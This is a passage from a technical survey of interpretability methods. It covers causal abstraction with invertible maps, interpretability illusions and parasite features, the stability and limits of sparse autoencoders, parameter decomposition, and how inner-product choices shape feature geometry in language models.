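Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite. Texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
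- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would clearly produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers swaps that insert values some input would have produced, which are the only kind DAS uses.

The proof constructs the map φ, for example for a network that adds a, b and c, with base input (1,2,3) and source input (4,6,9). The first step is to choose φ so that no two activations that inputs can cause share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because the set of these activations is countable and the set of real numbers is not. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire input, so a researcher can work out the value of any variable in the algorithm from the coordinate assigned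 to it.

A swap then puts the source's code in one coordinate and leaves the base's code in the others. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ may send it to any unused activation. If the hypothesis is that the network adds a and b first, the output should be 13, so φ⁻¹ can send the mixture to an unused activation that makes the network output 13. If the hypothesis is that the network adds b and c first, φ⁻¹ can send the mixture to one that makes it output 16. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Very small changes to them don't change the output, so there are enough unused ones for every mixture.

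This argument doesn't depend on how the network adds. It uses only a set of activations from the network for each possible total, and the map contains the rest of the algorithm. Putnam's labels for the rock worked in much the same way, except that these maps also give the correct result for every swap.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some language models have more possible outputs than their last layer can separate, but in practice models seem able to produce nearly all of them.

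### Maps that researchers can actually learn

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the activations unchanged and picks out neurons. The second rotates the activations. The third is a reversible neural network, which can bend activation space in complicated ways.

One task was the earlier puzzle about shapes and faces, with four short vectors in place of the symbols. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units each. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results fit the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the network holds the two results in its early layers. With the reversible maps, the algorithm fit almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference that suggested this disappeared.

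The reversible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about matching pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

In the second task, a language model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With reversible maps, IIA was near-perfect on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, so it doesn't guarantee these alignments.

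One algorithm copies the first of the four vectors and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had discarded the first vector, which would have broken one of the assumptions. Among 1.28 million inputs, they found no two with the same activation, so the information was still there. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it memorized them, getting over 99% right. With the usual 1.28 million swaps, it never got above 55%, even on the ones it had trained on.

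The network's activations help explain why the map failed. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs that agreed on both checks were about 45 times closer together than the closest from inputs that did not. The network had nearly merged inputs that differ only in which vectors they contain, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first vector. The failure is therefore some evidence about the network, although a larger map might have succeeded.

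The map in the proof is a giant lookup table, and building it requires knowing every activation and the correct output for every swap. A learned map is trained on only a sample of swaps, and a lookup table built from that sample would not cover the others. If a learned map also works on new swaps, some rule must cover them, and that rule may be in the network or in the map.

Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the untrained Pythia models on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in the maps' training data. When they tested the 410-million-parameter model on new names, they could not find a working map for the untrained version, even with a reversible network. For the trained version, a reversible network still worked perfectly and a rotation worked reasonably well. The most likely explanation is that the maps for the untrained model had learned to recognize particular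 names in its activations and were doing the task themselves.

### Whether linear maps are safe

Rotations looked better in these experiments. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the IIA of the best rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex reversible map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions and flat subspaces, but wrote that they could not justify this formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also do some of the task themselves.

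Allowing only linear maps can be too strict, because a rotation could miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks encode information this way. The restriction can also be too lenient, because linear maps can find variables that the network does not use.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this happens when researchers swap activations along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for one class of inputs and 1 for the other, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every normal input. If the base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), replacing the base's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the source's gives (0, 1). The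 difference in the first coordinate has changed the second, so the output changes as if the network normally used the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction, is an author of both papers.)

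Much of the dispute concerns directions that have no effect on later layers. In the h₁+h₂ network, the direction of h₁ lies partly along the difference h₁−h₂, which does not affect the output, but h₁ is plainly a cause of it. A test that rejected every direction with a component that has no effect would reject h₁, so Wu and colleagues are right that such a component is not a fault in itself.

A swap that creates an activation the network would not normally have, as happened with the values 6.5 and 7.5, is not always at fault either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones. The diagonal swap is harder to defend because its effect depends entirely on a coordinate that is inactive on every normal input.

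### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, removes the need for a silent coordinate. A parasite feature joins a direction that detects one property of the input to a direction that steers an unrelated part of the output. The network may normally use both directions, but not together.

Their opening example starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. They add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. They then test the hypothesis that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are", using "the man next to the counter" as the base input and "the woman next to the counter" as the source input.

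Let the first coordinate be the new neuron and the second a direction for grammatical number. The model chooses "is" when the second coordinate is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so they have the same negative second coordinate. A swap along the direction halfway between the axes adds half of the difference in gender to each coordinate.

| Map | Base, "the man" | Source, "the woman" | After the swap | Verb |
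|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | (−1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are |
| Rotation by 45° | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | (0, −2) | is |
| Linear map | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | (1, 1) | are |

In the first row, the woman's gender makes the man's verb plural, even though the gender neuron is connected to nothing. In the second row, the model has higher confidence that the subject is singular, and the rotation fails. No other angle would do better, because a 45-degree rotation gives the largest possible push along the second coordinate.

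A general linear map has no such limit. For a swap of one coordinate, with activations h_b and h_s for the base and source, Sutter and colleagues show that the altered activation is

h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w.

The map reads the difference between source and base along the vector r and writes the change along the vector w. It is linear and invertible if ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. A rotation must read and write along the same direction, but a general linear map can read gender and write mostly number, with any strength. The last row of the table uses r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2).

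A stronger push also magnifies small differences between inputs of the same class. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two classes are far enough apart, and the inputs within each are close enough together, that the push changes the output between classes but not within them. The detecting and steering directions can even be at right angles. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

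They looked for parasites in real models with maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear map to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1b, which handles gender and number well, they found a map under which the subject's gender controls the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, discussed earlier, came from a map of the same kind. A standard benchmark for interpretability methods treats the carry as a plausible variable, but rotations had failed to locate it. Deleting the two dimensions the map used hurt the model's addition only slightly more than deleting two random ones.

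For every whole number from 1 to 9, Sutter and colleagues also found a map by which the presence of a carry shifts the model's answer by that amount, and each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. They also had the model judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and found a map by which the topic, food or entertainment, controls the judgment. The map worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, and on average it raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37.

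### Reasons for restricting the map

Researchers could keep trying different kinds of mapping until one gave the algorithm they expected. To avoid this, they need a reason for choosing a kind of mapping that doesn't depend on which algorithm it gives.

One reason to penalize complex maps is that the network need not perform any computation that the map performs, so a high score from a complex map is weaker evidence about the network. Researchers had the same worry about probes, which are small models that predict some property from a network's activations. They proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how long a description it needs. But neither the worry nor these measures determine how much extra accuracy should make up for extra complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to set this trade-off, and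 report that the debate about probes never produced one. A complexity penalty might also fail to rule out the false carry variable, because the maps that found it add only a two-by-two matrix to a rotation.

A better-justified control is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high, it cannot be evidence of anything the network learned in training. This reasoning applies whichever algorithm the researcher hopes to find, and it discredits the near-perfect scores for the name task when the test sentences reuse names. A high score on the random network does not show that the algorithm is wrong, since the trained model may run it anyway. The control probably also misses parasites. A random network is unlikely to have a direction that moves a sum by ten, so a map that exploits one would fail on the untrained model and work on the trained one.

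Held-out tests are justified because saying that a network implements an algorithm is a claim about every input in the algorithm's domain, including those not used to fit the map. How much the tests show depends on what the researcher holds out. The maps for the untrained model still worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on new names. Parasites can pass even demanding tests, as the sentiment map did when every noun and adjective was new. They may rely on real regularities in how the model represents its inputs, in which case there is no reason to expect them to fail on new inputs.

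Fitting the same kind of map to rival algorithms catches more. The gender algorithm succeeds under intervention even though the model's ordinary answers contradict it, so these maps can make a false algorithm look true. The shifts by 1 to 9 are harder to rule out, because a model could in principle subtract seven from its answer whenever there is a carry, then add seven back, and still get every sum right. Nobody thinks Llama does this, but that is a judgment about plausibility, and the test does not depend on it. If a shift by seven and a shift by ten both pass, passing is no reason to prefer ten.

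Sutter and colleagues also suggest looking at where ordinary inputs fall in the coordinates the map found. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects were already in the region where interventions produce singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region for plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, all the inputs lay in a neutral zone, where they were separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. If a network uses a variable to choose its output, the variable's normal values should produce the normal outputs, whatever the algorithm. This is a good reason to distrust the carry map. But the two directions need not be at right angles in every parasite, so a parasite could look more natural than these did.

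All these tests evaluate a map after it has been chosen. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, offer a principle for restricting maps in advance. They divide a representation's coordinates into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They then identify the changes of coordinates that are sure to preserve every interpretation built on those blocks: any invertible change within a block, linear or not, followed by any reordering that keeps track of which coordinates belong to which block.

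Their example of a change that fails starts with two binary coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each standing for one variable. It replaces X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and keeps X₂ as Y₂. The first variable then depends on both new coordinates, and setting X₁ to 0 means copying Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The translation that turned circuit M\* into circuit M mixes two variables in the same way, so this rule would treat those circuits as different. It would also forbid joining gender to number if they are in different blocks.

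The theorem only covers what is guaranteed, so a change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular interpretation. Zaghw and colleagues give a case in which the mixed-in value appears twice and cancels out. Their only experiment is small and uses synthetic data. They trained ten autoencoders in addition to a reference model, and four were accurate enough to use. Edits to a block in the reference model had nearly the intended effect when transferred to those four.

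The rule is independently justified because it follows from preserving every interpretation of the blocks, not from favoring one. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given. If every neuron is its own block, the rule forbids most rotations and so excludes the distributed variables that DAS was designed to find. If a whole layer is one block, the only permitted swap replaces the entire activation, so the output matches the source input's output whatever algorithm the network runs.

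## Whether sparse dictionaries recover the network's own units

Zaghw and colleagues' rule applies only after somebody has divided a network's activations into blocks. Researchers often look for such blocks with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Many hope these directions are the features the network itself uses.

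Given an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes an amount fᵢ for each entry, which is zero for most entries. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its amount and adds the results to a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the SAE to minimize the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the amounts, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each amount by the length of dᵢ keeps the SAE from lowering the penalty by using smaller amounts of longer directions. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input.

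The hope that this procedure finds the network's own features depends on two hypotheses set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). One is that networks represent concepts as directions. The other, superposition, is that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although they trained the SAE only on text. Changing the amounts of some entries changed the model's behavior in ways that fit those entries' meanings. But the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the entries capture the model's computations.

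### An entry for red squares

Suppose a network represents "red" by a direction a and "square" by a direction b, and its activations take the values a, b and a+b equally often. The dictionary {a, b} rebuilds all three exactly, with one, one and two active entries, or 4/3 on average. The dictionary {a, b, a+b} also rebuilds them exactly, with only one active entry for each. The penalty in the formula also favors the larger dictionary. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, a+b has length √2, so the average penalty (before multiplying by λ) falls from 1.33 to 1.14.

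A dictionary with an entry for "red square" as well as "red" and "square" therefore scores better on sparsity. This doesn't show that the network has a unit for red squares. Later layers might read "red" and "square" separately, or respond only to the combination. The activations at this layer are the same in both cases, so an SAE trained on them would find the same dictionary.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With only two entries, {a, b} is the sparsest exact dictionary, because rebuilding b from {a, a+b} would require a negative amount of a, which is not allowed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough entries, there is an optimal dictionary in which each activation has a single entry pointing from the constant c to it. Activations in the same direction from c can share an entry.

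Large dictionaries can contain fine distinctions that don't exist in the source of the data. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of penalty weights.

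### Unique, complete and atomic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal list of units as unique, complete and made up of atomic units, which do not break down into smaller ones. They call units that meet all three conditions canonical.

One way to test uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the entries of the two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for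 identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, given a choice of inner product.)

With about 33,000 entries on a layer of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. With 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that a person could interpret.

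Leask and colleagues found much more agreement when they compared SAEs of the same size for GPT-2 small, with 94% of the entries having a close match. Their SAEs were smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and they compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with smaller dictionaries and with a sparsity penalty. The share of features that recur therefore depends on the SAE as well as the network.

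Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. If that is the whole explanation, a better search could remove the disagreement, as the epistemic reading would predict, though the resulting dictionary might still contain an entry for red squares. Some of the disagreement may also be notational, with different runs using different axes for the same subspace. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable entries had little individual effect and were concentrated in subspaces that recurred across runs.

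To test whether smaller SAEs are complete, Leask and colleagues added entries to them from larger ones. Adding an entry improves the reconstruction if it supplies information the smaller SAE lacks, and worsens it if it only duplicates what is there. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE with 768 entries. Adding these 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

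To test whether the first SAE's entries could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on its decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

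The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many dictionary entries have interpretable parts, but it doesn't show that those parts are the network's units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and as Shi and colleagues note, the test did not involve the network's activations or any intervention on them. A network could use a direction for Einstein as a single unit even if that direction is close to a sum of others.

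### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, a broad entry often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one entry for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, because both entries are easy to identify.

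Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one entry is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that specific word is active instead. The "short" entry's direction lies partly along the direction for "starts with S", so the SAE can still rebuild the activation.

A variation on the red square example shows why this happens. Let a stand for "starts with S" and b for whatever else distinguishes "short". Because "short" always starts with S, b never occurs alone, and the only activations are a and a+b. Rebuilding "short" takes two entries from the dictionary {a, b} but only one from {a, a+b}, which is no larger. With the second dictionary, the entry a does not activate on "short".

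Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the broader feature into the entry for the narrower one. Every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are specific to a first-letter task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

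An intervention showed that the network still uses the broad feature on "short". Removing the "short" entry's contribution sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When the researchers first took the part along "starts with S" out of the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. So in this case, the dictionary divides the activation differently from how the network uses it.

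Dorrell traces splitting and absorption to the training objective. Under a sparsity penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. It therefore can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses, however the network represents dogs. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no exceptions among about 14 million pairs of entries, tested on the kind of text used to train the SAE. So if an SAE contains no hierarchy of features, researchers cannot conclude that the network has none.

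### When a sparse description is unique

Sparse dictionaries are provably unique under some conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data generated by combining at most k entries at a time from a dictionary of m entries. They assume that two different combinations of at most k entries never give the same result. With enough samples from every possible set of k entries, any other dictionary of m entries that rebuilds the data exactly, also using at most k at a time, must be the same as the original except for the order and scale of its entries.

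The theorem establishes uniqueness only among dictionaries with a given number of entries, m, and a given number active at a time, k. It doesn't determine which m and k match the network. With m = 3 and k = 1, {a, b, a+b} meets the theorem's conditions, so it is the only solution for the red and square data, whether or not the network uses the combination a+b.

The theorem also requires samples from every possible set of active entries, and a dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active at a time has more than 10⁹⁶ such sets. Samples from fewer sets may be enough in practice, but many sets could never occur. For instance, no word has both S and T as its first letter, so entries for those two features would never be active together.

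Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that a model builds its representations from M "atomic" features, using at most K for any input, and that different sparse combinations of these features are clearly distinguishable. They prove that, if the inputs are also varied enough, no dictionary of any size whose sparse combinations are equally distinguishable can rebuild every representation using fewer than K entries at a time. Such a dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

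The theorem's condition on variety requires the amounts of the features to vary freely. The example of the red square, where a third entry reduced the maximum from two active entries to one, doesn't meet this condition. The combined entry helps there only because red and square always mix in the same proportions. If the activations included a+2b, 3a+b and every other mixture, an entry for a+b would cover only one of them, and no finite dictionary could have an entry for each. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about features that come in degrees than about features that are either present or absent. It also requires every set of K features to occur together, so it has the same difficulty with S and T.

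Peng and colleagues also prove that, with suitable sparsity and data, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common atomic features first. They tested three consequences on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries:

- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the median was 1%.
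- Broad and narrow features in known hierarchies, such as places and species, were both easiest to find in the two largest sizes. An entry for texts starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again.

These results are evidence against the view that dictionaries become steadily more fragmented as they grow. They are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because 70% of 4,096 entries is only about 2% of the entries in the largest SAE. They are also compatible with Dorrell's, because a sparsity penalty always rewards less activation, while the TopK SAEs in these tests gain nothing by using fewer active entries than they are allowed. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit on active entries as the largest ones, the entry for "a" no longer got worse at intermediate sizes. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may come mainly from setting this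 limit too low.

### Stable features and features in use

Peng and colleagues' tests all compare dictionaries with one another or with labels people supplied. They show that some features are stable, but not that the model uses them.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and use nearly the same amount of each entry for each input. Runs with identical dictionaries can still use them differently. If a dictionary contains four directions with d₁+d₂ = d₃+d₄, one run may rebuild that sum from the first two and another from the last two. The paper proves that SAEs are nearly identifiable if they rebuild the activations well, the inputs are varied enough, and the dictionary entries used for those inputs are nearly at right angles to each other.

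They made three changes to the TopK SAE to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows the results of adding them one at a time. Overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

| Version | Error, synthetic data | Overlap, synthetic data | Error, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
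| Negative amounts allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| Penalty for similar directions added | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| More powerful encoder added | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data from a known dictionary, the three changes together made the SAE almost perfectly stable. On Pythia, the same version had the lowest error and the least overlap. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training doesn't find the best solution. Alternatively, Pythia's activations, unlike the synthetic data, may not be sums of a few directions from a fixed list.

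Nelson and colleagues regard stability as a minimum requirement, since two runs that identify different mechanisms cannot both be right if there is one true mechanism. But stability alone is easy to achieve. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, regardless of how the network uses them. Shi and colleagues mention a type of SAE that seemed stable because every run had started from the same dictionary. Its advantage in stability disappeared when the runs started from independent dictionaries.

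Common measures of quality don't establish that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered the network's own units. Shi and colleagues report experiments by Korznikov and colleagues on SAEs whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values while other parts were trained. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of how well a description predicts when a dictionary entry is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On one test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. SAEs with random directions did markedly worse on a harder test, which required controlling the name-completion task with only a few edits.

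Minimizing reconstruction error can also favor the wrong directions, because the error depends on how much a direction varies, not on how it affects the model. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 entries to the direction that varied most at one site. Beyond the first position in the text, interventions on that direction had no effect on the model. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted only two entries to that direction.

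### Dividing the weights instead

Some researchers try to find a network's units in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components of its weights that give the shortest description of its behavior, averaged over the training data. The components should be faithful to the network and as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that this method estimates which components matter for an input, adds up only those, and runs the network with the resulting weights. It then adjusts the components so that the output matches the full network's.

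This procedure has an advantage over an ordinary SAE because the components have to reproduce what the network does, not just its activations at one layer. The components must also sum to the original weights, which makes it harder to add a combination of existing components as an extra one. Suppose the weights W are the sum of Wₐ, which processes "red", and W_b, which processes "square". Adding Wₐ+W_b as a third component would bring the total to 2W, so it is not allowed.

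The two parts could still be merged into one component that is in use on every input. Whether this shortens the description depends on how complexity is measured. If each part counts as one unit and the merged component as two, and red, square and red-square inputs are equally common, the separate parts use 4/3 units per input on average and the merged component uses 2. If red and square always occurred together, both descriptions would use 2 units per input, so separating the parts would not shorten the description.

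*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a later version of the method to a language model and uses the results to edit the model's weights by hand. Such edits can test whether a component does what its label suggests, which agreement between training runs cannot. In the attention layers, the components typically span several heads. In He and colleagues' certificates for circuits, the units are whole heads, so if these components are the better units, the certificates remain valid but describe a division that splits components between heads.

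## How the choice of basis and inner product affects which directions count as features

When Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries, they required matching directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A cosine depends on an inner product, which is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The general form is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv,

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨v, v⟩ positive for every nonzero v. If M is the identity matrix, this is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The length of v is the square root of ⟨v, v⟩. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and they are orthogonal if it is 0.

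A basis is a set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The entries of an activation are its weights in the basis that the software uses. Changing the basis changes the entries, and can change the dot product of two activations' entries. Researchers who call two features similar, orthogonal or independent because of the angle between them have therefore already chosen an inner product, usually the dot product of the stored numbers.

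### The same scores with different angles

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation h with an output vector w for that word. Suppose we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by the inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ. No score changes, because

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh.

The angles can change a lot. The table uses A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], two activations x and y, and one output vector w.

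| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| y | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| w | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Score of w on x | 2 | 2 |
| Score of w on y | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of x and y | 0.71 | 0 |

x and y would also be orthogonal if we kept the original numbers and used the inner product defined by M = AᵀA = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

The choice of basis and inner product can change the result of an experiment. Suppose a researcher deletes the feature x from the activation y by subtracting the part of y that lies along x. With the original coordinates and the dot product, this leaves (0, 1), and the score falls from 3 to 1. In the transformed coordinates, y has no part along x, so the subtraction changes nothing and the score stays at 3.

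Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted invertible matrices into trained image classifiers and compensated for them in the final layer, so the predictions stayed the same. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average, and an activation kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbors (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.72).

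### The causal inner product

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that this can mean at least three things: that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a common direction, that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation, or that adding a vector to an activation changes the concept. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities they produce, so it does not select an inner product, and choosing one requires a further principle.

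Their principle concerns concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

Each concept has two representations. The unembedding representation, γ_W, is the common direction of the differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". It works as a probe because, if the next word is "queen" or "king", the log odds of "queen" over "king" are proportional to its dot product with the activation. The embedding representation, λ_W, is the common direction of the differences between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding λ_W to an activation changes the log odds for gender but not for any separable concept.

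Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes all separable concepts orthogonal. Under certain conditions, it also converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction. To find such an inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, being French is uncorrelated with being feminine, and likewise for other separable concepts. They then use

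⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using this inner product is equivalent to "whitening" the output vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The covariance changes along with the coordinates, so the formula gives the same value before and after a transformation like A.

The formula is still one of many possible choices. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d+1)/2 adjustable numbers, and orthogonality imposes d(d−1)/2 constraints on them. The d numbers left free set how much each concept's direction counts. Suppose two separable concepts lie along the axes of a plane. The vector (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the first axis if both concepts count equally, and 0.95 if the first counts nine times as much. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for fixing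 these numbers and pick the simplest values. Weighting words by how often they occur in text would give another covariance, and so another inner product that is unaffected by changes of coordinates.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each concept, they estimated a direction from all but one of its word pairs and compared it with the remaining pair. For every concept except thing⇒part (as in "bus" and "seats"), the concept's pairs matched the direction much better than random word pairs did. Most of the concepts' directions were nearly orthogonal to each other. When they added the male⇒female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen".

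In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product did this but the ordinary dot product did not.

### What orthogonality shows after whitening

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. It mainly criticizes a follow-up paper on categories of concepts, but the argument also applies to the original paper. After whitening, words for joy had roughly zero projection on the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin" also looked orthogonal, as did categories in an untrained model with random output vectors.

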